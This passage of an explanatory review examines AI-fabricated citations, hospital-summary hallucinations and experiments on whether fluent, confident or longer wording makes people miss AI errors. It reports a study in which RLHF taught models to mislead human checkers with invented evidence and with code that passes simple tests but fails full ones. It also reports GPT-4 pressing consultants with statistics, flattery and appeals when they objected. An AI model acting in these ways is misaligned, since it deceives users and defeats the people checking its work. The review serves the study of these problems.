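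Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for invented references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They classed a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. These appeared in 2,810 papers, about one in 880.

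The rate stayed at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. It began to climb in mid-2024, reached 51.3 at the end of 2025, and was 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This is much better evidence than the court count, because a larger number of papers alone cannot raise the rate. But the rate is calculated over all papers, including those written without AI, so it can rise as more authors use AI even if each model invents fewer references. Topaz and colleagues suspect language models but do not rule out changes in indexing or more activity by paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale.

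An analysis that *Nature* covered in November 2026 suggests that the models themselves have improved. Researchers took 50 language model behaviours reported in earlier publications and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the newer models invented almost no references or none at all. Topaz responded that invented references in published papers have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

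The analysis was a blog post without peer review, and HalluHard reported much worse results for models without web search. Both results could be correct, because HalluHard used specialised questions and did not cover models from late 2026. Publication in biomedicine also typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission, so the papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the tools authors used in the second half of 2025 or earlier.

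Estimates of the total number of hallucinated citations vary widely. Another group estimated that papers in four repositories contained 146,900 of them in 2025 (Science and Culture, *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI*, 2026). Three of the repositories mainly host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Topaz's group searched only the fourth, PubMed Central, and he calls his group's figures "conservative underestimates" (Rock-Torcivia, *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, 2026). The totals differ too much in scope and method for the gap between them to show a trend.

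Topaz began the audit after making the mistake himself. He told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted an invented citation (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). He missed it despite having studied AI for 15 years, and it passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

Reviewers can easily miss such references because they match the topic, follow the right format and often name real researchers. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had only one or two invented references, while the average paper in the audit had about 39 references in total. If one of 39 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has only a 13% chance of finding it. Checking all of them would find it, which is why Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automatic checks before publication. By the time of the audit, publishers had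 taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. They had corrected or retracted the rest for reasons unrelated to the references.

### Summaries of hospital records

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a 2026 preprint in which Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a tool that summarises patients' records in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers built a detector that split each summary into small factual claims and checked them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another 5, and then ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

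This rate has a clear denominator, but a program did almost all the checking. Physicians judged only 295 claims in the validation set and agreed with the detector on all but nine (96.95%). If the detector misjudges about 3% of all claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% (if every mistake is a false alarm) to about 15% (if every mistake is a missed hallucination). Five summaries are also too few to show that the detector works equally well on all kinds of patients.

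Hallucination rates in medicine also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. The 671 summaries contained about 60 claims each, and the detector flagged an average of about seven per summary. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%, in a study of primary care in Africa. Human evaluators judged each of those responses as a whole. In one error, the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision instead of "fair general condition". The tools, tasks and evaluators all differed, so the two percentages do not show that one model hallucinates less than the other.

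Doctors who use such tools may not report all the errors that a systematic check would find. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected physicians' written comments on 147 summaries of real patients' records. Only five comments mentioned hallucinations, while 46 mentioned omissions. The tool may have rarely hallucinated, but doctors can also easily miss a false detail if they don't check the patient's notes.

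*Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) gives more direct evidence that busy doctors let errors through. The study, run by the hospital group NYU Langone on 100 admissions, compared how residents, doctors still in training, edited summaries of hospital stays drafted by either a physician or a language model. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in the physician drafts. The residents may have trusted the polished text too much. They may also have edited less because the AI drafts were better in other ways, so the study does not isolate the effect of smooth writing.

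### Errors that nobody caught

The clerk, the judge, the editor and the senior physicians all found errors that another professional had let through. But such cases become known only when someone catches the error. As Charlotin told Hiltzik, "I can only cover cases where people got caught."

His database misses cases for other reasons too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that judges do not mention every hallucination they spot, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the usual legal databases.

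News readers are even less likely to find errors, because few of them open the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a survey in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Unlike most readers, the journalists in the EBU study opened the sources, so the error rates they found can't show how many mistakes ordinary readers notice.

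Topaz's group looked for titles that did not exist, so their audit would miss a reference to a real paper that does not support the claim. On HalluHard, such errors were far more common than invented sources when models could search the web. An audit of titles alone could therefore show a large improvement while most of the errors remained.

This makes the decline in court cases ambiguous. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that a legal scholar whose research found the decline also warned of risks beyond hallucinations. Suppose models used to put 1,000 errors into court filings each year and people caught 500. The number caught would fall to 300 if models made only 600 errors and people still caught half, or if models still made 1,000 errors and people caught only 30%. Only the first change would be good news. To tell which one happened, researchers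 need texts in which they already know where the errors are.

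## Experiments on whether fluent wording makes false statements believable

Nobody can isolate the effect of smooth writing in court filings or hospital notes, because these texts also differ in content, length and confidence. Psychologists were studying a simpler version of the problem long before chatbots. They take statements they know to be true or false, change only how easy each one is to process, and ask people whether it is true. They use "fluency" for anything that makes a statement easier to process, including the colour of the letters.

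### Statements that are easier to read

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 undergraduates judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, this happened whether or not the statement was true.

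The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments that again varied colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests they were easier to process, but did not judge them true more often. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements, which had raised belief in a 2008 study, also had no effect. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of fluency on truth judgments may not be as robust as researchers had thought.

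Colour is also a poor stand-in for wording, because changing it leaves the words the same. Rhyme is a closer stand-in. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhymed sayings to be more accurate than unrhymed ones. For example, "haste makes waste" rhymes, while "hurrying makes waste" gives much the same advice without rhyming. Speech may have a similar effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* cites an experiment by Lev-Ari and Keysar in which people rated information as more truthful when the speech was easy to understand.

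### Believing more of everything, or telling true from false less well

Fluent wording could make people miss more errors in two ways. It could bias them toward believing any statement, true or false, or it could reduce their ability to tell true statements from false ones, which is called discrimination.

Suppose a reader judges 100 true statements and 100 false ones, accepting those whose plausibility is above a fixed cut-off. Plausibility follows a bell curve in each group, and true statements are on average one standard deviation more plausible than false ones. If the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, the reader accepts 69 true statements and 31 false ones.

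Now suppose someone rewrites all 200 statements more smoothly. If the new wording adds half a standard deviation of plausibility to every statement, the reader accepts 84 true statements and 50 false ones. If it instead shrinks the difference in average plausibility between true and false statements to 0.4 standard deviations, with the cut-off still halfway between the two averages, the reader accepts 58 true statements and 42 false ones.

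| | Original wording | Bias | Loss of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 69% | 84% | 58% |
| False statements accepted (miss rate) | 31% | 50% | 42% |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 138 | 134 | 116 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

AUROC here measures how well readers rank true statements above false ones. A bias toward accepting every statement leaves it unchanged, while a reduced ability to tell true from false lowers it. The miss rate rises in both cases, so an experiment that shows people only false statements can't distinguish the two. It has to include true statements as well and record how often people accept them.

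A reader can correct a bias by being more sceptical of everything, but needs other evidence, such as the source, to make up for lost discrimination. A bias may not do much harm if nearly all the statements are true. With 950 true statements and 50 false ones, the bias in the table would raise the number of correct judgements from about 690 to about 820, because the reader would reject fewer true statements. The number of false statements accepted would still rise, from about 15 to 25.

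Reber and Schwarz found a bias toward believing statements that were easy to read, whether or not they were true. Their experiment gives no sign that legible text makes people worse at telling true statements about geography from false ones.

### What repetition does to belief

The best evidence that ease of processing affects belief comes from experiments on repetition. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the earliest, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of various statements, some of them false, such as the claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, the participants rated a mixture of old and new statements and gave the repeated ones higher truth ratings. Fazio and colleagues later found the effect even when people knew that the information was wrong.

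*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised judged truth by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect of colour in the 1999 experiment. The average was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. So repetition also biases people towards judging statements true, with no sign that it makes them worse at telling true statements from false ones.

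These averages are adjusted for the tendency of small studies with unimpressive results to go unpublished. The adjustment was needed because *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) had found that 96% of the studies reported statistically significant results, a suspiciously high share. The effect size also varied a great deal between studies. It was 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines.

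The later effect of repetition was 0.47 when people had simply read a statement the first time they saw it, but only 0.10 when they had judged whether it was true. General warnings that some statements might be false had no detectable effect. But people later rated statements first shown with phrases such as "it is unlikely that" as less true than new ones, though this result rests on only seven estimates.

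These findings about repetition are hard to apply to polished prose. Repetition may make a statement more believable because the statement becomes easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth, or because repetition strengthens the links in memory between the statement's ideas. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating the exact words and repeating only the meaning, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a particular phrasing. The findings are more directly relevant to chatbots that repeat their own mistakes, as models in HalluHard did with some incorrect references, which a reader might find more convincing the second time.

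### When clumsy wording was a warning

People may have good reason to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) proposes that they rely on this cue according to how well it has matched the truth in their experience. A reviewer of the Ye paper makes a similar point in the published *Peer Review File*. Coherent and widely accepted statements tend to be easier to process, but people don't notice when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as a clear font. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, participants learned the opposite rule, that easy statements were false, but they learned it less readily when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

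If clumsy writing used to accompany errors, readers lose a useful clue when a system always writes well. Suppose an old translation program produces 100 accurate sentences, 10 of them clumsy, and 100 inaccurate ones, 60 of them clumsy. A reader who doesn't know the original language rejects every clumsy sentence and so misses 40 errors. A new program makes just as many errors but writes every sentence smoothly, so a reader using the same rule accepts every sentence and misses all 100 errors.

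Fluency can make errors harder to detect in a third way, even if readers respond to smooth wording as they always have. A reader who accepts every smooth sentence and rejects every clumsy one may have used that habit to tell good translations from bad ones, but it stops helping once all the sentences are smooth. If a psychologist assigned smooth and clumsy wording to true and false sentences at random, the same habit would appear as pure bias. Such experiments can therefore reveal the habit, but they can't measure how much readers lose when the clue disappears.

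The loss doesn't necessarily leave readers worse off. If the new program made only 20 errors in 200 sentences, the reader would miss all 20 but still accept half as many errors as before.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how people respond to two kinds of bad translation: clumsy ones and smooth but misleading ones. In this pilot study, 89 people read five machine translations of news passages, each followed by a human translation of the same passage, and rated their trust in the system as they went along. The first three translations and the fifth were good, and were the same for everyone. The fourth was good for 29 people, clumsy for 32, and smooth but misleading for 28.

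Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered as soon as the next good one appeared. After the misleading translation, trust in the system fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. People's trust in the misleading translation itself didn't fall after they saw the human version. It was 3.00 before and 3.11 after, a negligible difference.

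Participants may not have noticed that the two versions conflicted. Before showing them the human translation, Martindale and Carpuat asked a comprehension question whose correct answer matched the mistranslation, which may have reinforced the wrong meaning. The researchers did not check whether participants had understood the human version. Each group also saw only one example. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise successful readers misunderstood it, so it was reasonable to distrust it.

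The study is most useful as support for the argument that readers lose a clue to errors when the writing becomes fluent. Its participants trusted badly written text less, which was usually sensible in translation because sentences with low fluency scores generally had low accuracy scores too. In a large 2016 competition, only 434 of 43,911 machine-translated segments were fluent but misleading. Martindale and Carpuat were already concerned that the newer neural systems wrote more fluently but sometimes produced text unrelated to the original.

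Language models make so few grammar and spelling mistakes that these are now even less useful as a clue to factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), raters found such mistakes in only about 1% of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. In a second experiment on the same kinds of task, the researchers themselves found factual errors in about 20% of ordinary model outputs, so bad grammar or spelling could have revealed only a small fraction of the factual errors.

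### Confident wording in answers from language models

Nearly everything language models write is fluent, so experiments with them have mostly varied confidence or length instead of fluency. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. The models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Paid raters marked each text for factual errors and were told to use Google or Wikipedia to check. The researchers also checked a subset carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates.

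| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers | Raters' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found errors in nearly twice as many of the assertive texts as the cautious ones, but the raters found errors in fewer of the assertive texts. Whether the language was simple or complex made little difference to the raters, so confidence seems to have mattered more than how hard the text was to read.

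Some of the texts that raters flagged may have been correct, so the last column is not the share of errors they caught. The instructions also changed the content of the texts, not only their style. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and the table leaves out refusals, which were far more common under the cautious instruction. The pattern looks like a bias that makes raters less likely to flag any text that sounds confident, whether or not it is correct. But the published rates don't show how often raters flagged correct texts in each style, so raters may also have been worse at telling correct texts from incorrect ones when the wording was confident.

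Raters also rated texts that sounded more assertive higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.68. If developers post-train a model on such ratings, they may teach it to sound more certain without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) changed only the phrase that introduced an answer. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's", so people usually relied on an answer even when it made no claim of certainty. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases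 mean little. All these phrases are fluent, and the large differences between them come from stated confidence.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges help people reach the right answer. In theSStudy, 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw AI answers from a fictional search engine. Of those three, one saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and one saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, regardless of whether they were right.

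People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar effects, but these were weaker and not statistically significant.

Random hedges improved accuracy even though they gave no information about which answers were wrong. A reduced bias toward accepting the system's answers is enough to explain this. Suppose half of the answers are wrong, and people follow 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. They are then right on 60% of the questions, because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. If hedges make every answer seem less plausible by 0.4 standard deviations, people follow about 81% of the right answers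 and 55% of the wrong ones, and their score rises to 63%. Participants could also open the system's linked sources, so some may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones by checking.

The benefit of random hedging depends on how often the system is wrong. If people agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would score 87% without hedges and 79% with them. As models improve, hedging everything becomes a worse remedy, and it matters more that hedges appear on the answers likely to be wrong.

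### Longer explanations and wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied both the confidence and the length of the models' explanations. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

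In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They overestimated how often the models were right. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less accurately than the models' internal confidence did, which Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. The overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot could easily have expected better.

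In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine versions, which combined low, medium or high expressed confidence with three lengths. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is evidence of a bias in favour of long answers, but not evidence about fluent wording, because readers may have responded to any extra reasons in the longer explanations.

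Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that an unsure model sounded unsure. People's estimates of the models' accuracy moved closer to the truth, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the random hedges in Kim's experiment, these hedges carried information about whether an answer was likely to be right. Models' ordinary explanations leave out much of that information, so the study supports a version of the lost-clue argument in which the missing clue is expressed doubt rather than clumsy wording.

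Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It is confident on 100 of them and gets 80 right, and it is unsure on the other 100 and gets 30 right. If every answer sounds confident and readers accept 90% of them, they accept 81 of the 90 wrong answers. If the unsure answers sound unsure, and readers accept only 30% of those but still 90% of the rest, they accept 39 wrong answers. They also accept fewer right answers, 81 of the 110 instead of 99. The model was confident in 18 of the 39 wrong answers they still accept, so wording that reflects its confidence would not warn readers about those.

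## Experiments on whether people miss more errors from better models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that a supplied text did not support. OpenAI warned in the same report that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". People come to trust a model when it is right about subjects they know, which presumably makes them less careful on subjects they don't.

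The warning also mentioned that models were becoming more convincing. This is a separate problem from trust, which leads people to check less, because a convincing error can get past someone who checks carefully. Both raise the miss rate, but urging people to check more helps mainly with the errors they miss because of trust.

### When the number of undetected errors rises

The rate of undetected errors is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors people miss. If a model answers 20% of questions wrongly and people miss 30% of those errors, 6% of its answers are undetected errors. If its successor answers 5% wrongly and people miss 60% of those errors, the figure is 3%. The successor leaves people with half as many undetected errors, even though they are twice as likely to miss each error it makes.

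The rate of undetected errors, which is the error rate times the miss rate, rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If the successor's error rate were 15% instead of 5%, any miss rate above 40% would push the rate of undetected errors above the old model's 6%, and a miss rate of 60% would bring it to 9%. At an error rate of 5%, the miss rate would have to exceed 120%, which is impossible. In general, if a new model's error rate is lower than the old model's rate of undetected errors, people accept fewer wrong answers per question even if they stop checking altogether.

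A rise in the share of errors people miss can therefore cancel a modest improvement more easily than a large one. On HalluHard, GPT-5 hallucinated 71.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 58.8%. If people had missed 40% of GPT-5's errors, a rise to 49% would have cancelled the improvement. On Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as its predecessor, so the miss rate would have had to double to cancel the improvement.

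These are rates per answer, but people may ask a better model more questions. In the first example, 100 questions to the old model produce 6 undetected errors, while 300 questions to the new one produce 9. People may also start using the new model for decisions where a mistake does more harm.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

Zhou and colleagues measured how many wrong answers people accept, but other experiments are more informative about why people miss errors.

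*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. It found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Twelve programmers also compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and they failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. If that miss rate applied to all 517 answers, about 20% of them would contain errors that went unnoticed.

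All of the programmers tested code from at least one answer, and seven searched the web for unfamiliar terms. But 98% of ChatGPT's code examples had valid syntax, so mistakes seldom triggered the usual error message. Participants had most trouble when checking an answer meant running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough, easy-to-read explanations had misled them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missed errors. With so few people, the test could easily have failed to detect a link. The experiment also can't show how much the good writing contributed, because people don't always know what persuaded them and the experiment did not include the same errors in badly written answers.

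Some legal errors are also hard to catch because the answer used to be correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes model answers that are presented as applying an amended Indian statute but state outdated principles, and suggests this happens because the training text contains many older judgments and few recent ones. A student who looked up such a judgment could find that it exists and supports the answer, and would notice the error only if they knew that the law had changed.

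*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with other aids for checking claims. Eighty people, split into five groups, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he was fifth. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, correctly judged 78% of the claims.

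The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation had the right verdict on that claim:

| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

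When the explanation was wrong, people who read it accepted its verdict 65% of the time and were less accurate than people with no help. Over all the claims, though, people who read explanations were about as accurate as those who read passages (74% against 73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, explanations would beat passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. On the remaining 5%, they would still be more likely to go wrong with explanations than with passages. This is the pattern in the GPT-4 warning, although people would judge more claims correctly overall.

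Si and colleagues also asked people to explain their judgements. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason, given in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Readers would have this clue less often with a model that contradicted itself less, much as a fluent translation program removes the clue of clumsy wording.

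### A model trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether post-training can make a model's errors more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves having people rate a model's answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and then training the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

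The experiment compared models of 7 billion parameters before and after such training, so the models did not differ in size. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 checkers had three minutes and could consult the passage, though few people could read it all in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. None of the checkers knew whether an answer came from a model before or after the training.

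For the reading task, the researchers used one reward that imitated people's judgements of arguments about similar passages and another that imitated people's general preferences among chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Miss rate | All mistaken judgements |
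|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the rise in the miss rate became a rise in undetected errors. In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss would have.

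These figures also show that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply approving more of everything. In the first row, if correctness stayed exactly the same, approval rose by about 11 points for wrong answers and fell by about 5 for right ones, both as shares of all answers. In the other two rows, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. In the experiments on legible text and repetition, by contrast, people became more inclined to believe true and false statements alike.

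Less effort doesn't explain the result. Checkers used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which people noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more relevant and included convincing statistics. The programs became more complicated and harder to follow, so checkers relied on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test a checker wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier, clearer program passed 58% of the full set but usually failed a checker's first test. Fluency can't explain those missed errors, since the code had become less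 readable.

### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reading models had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. The researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded plausible but could not check whether they were true.

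When they repeated the training as published, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and wrote an argument for it. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy hardly rose, but it also did not fall as the reward increased.

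Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the restriction. They also found that the programming set-up cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and held the model's programs to 384 tokens, a limit that could encourage dense code.

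The critics reran only the reading task with the chatbot-preference reward and did not repeat the human experiment. They object to treating the trained models as typical products of post-training, since a developer would normally give a model enough information to answer. They don't dispute that checkers accepted more of these models' wrong answers. Wen's team also trained models with correctness itself as the reward, which made them more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

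Together, the two sets of results suggest that errors become more convincing when training rewards persuasive answers without checking whether they are true. Whether a newer model has this problem depends on how its developer trained it. Developers can automatically check the programs a model writes and score it on questions with known answers, but for open-ended advice they may have little to judge answers by except people's approval.

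### Checking less when errors are rare

About half the reading answers that Wen's checkers judged contained errors, and the checkers earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a mistaken one. Someone who uses a good chatbot every day has much less reason to expect a mistake. Research on visual search suggests that this difference matters. For instance, people who check X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

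A reader can miss more errors in this situation without becoming worse at recognising them. Suppose that how suspicious answers look to a reader follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, and that wrong answers look two standard deviations more suspicious on average. To make as many correct judgements as possible, the reader rejects an answer only if it is more likely wrong than right. When errors are rare, an answer must look very suspicious before the reader rejects it.

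| Error rate | Miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 28% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 38% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 68% | 3.4% |

The miss rate more than quadruples from the first row to the last, although the reader's ability to rank answers by suspicion stays the same. The share of answers that are undetected errors rises slightly as the error rate falls from 50% to 30%, then falls well below its starting point as the error rate drops further. The reader misses more errors but also wrongly rejects fewer right answers, less than 1% in the last row compared with 16% in the first.

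The calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. A doctor for whom accepting a wrong answer is far worse should be more suspicious than the calculation suggests. It also leaves out the possibility that people stop reading closely. But even someone who checked nothing would accept only 5 wrong answers per 100 in the last row, fewer than in any other row.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

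Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

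The doctors who received unaltered recommendations chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on its three unaltered cases, it got only about 62% of the flawed ones right. The course was evidently not enough to protect these doctors from the errors.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in a trial consulted ChatGPT, and calls the danger a "fluency trap". But the trial varied whether the advice was right, not how well it was written. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better on their own.

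It also doesn't show what happens when errors are rare, since half of the recommendations given to the second group were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and the doctors had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 89%, barely below that of the group with unaltered advice. But they might have been less careful with so few errors.

Doctors can also lose accuracy by making too little use of a model's good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no better than those with conventional resources, although the model scored higher on its own.

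Evidence from workplaces is also mixed on whether people trust AI blindly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that when hospitals piloted software that drafts replies to patients' messages, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The editing shows that someone read these messages before they were sent, though not that every false statement was caught. In the NYU Langone study, however, residents edited AI drafts more lightly than drafts written by physicians, which points towards blind trust.

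### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment on office work that researchers from Harvard and other universities conducted with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used the model performed 23% worse than those who worked without it, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank. Even those who had been warned about wrong answers did not challenge them.

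Several of the same researchers also studied what happened when consultants did question GPT-4. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how 72 consultants used it to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts. When a consultant asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically kept its recommendation and supplied more statistics to support it. After further objections, its replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. If the consultant persisted, its replies used a wider range of arguments and appeals.

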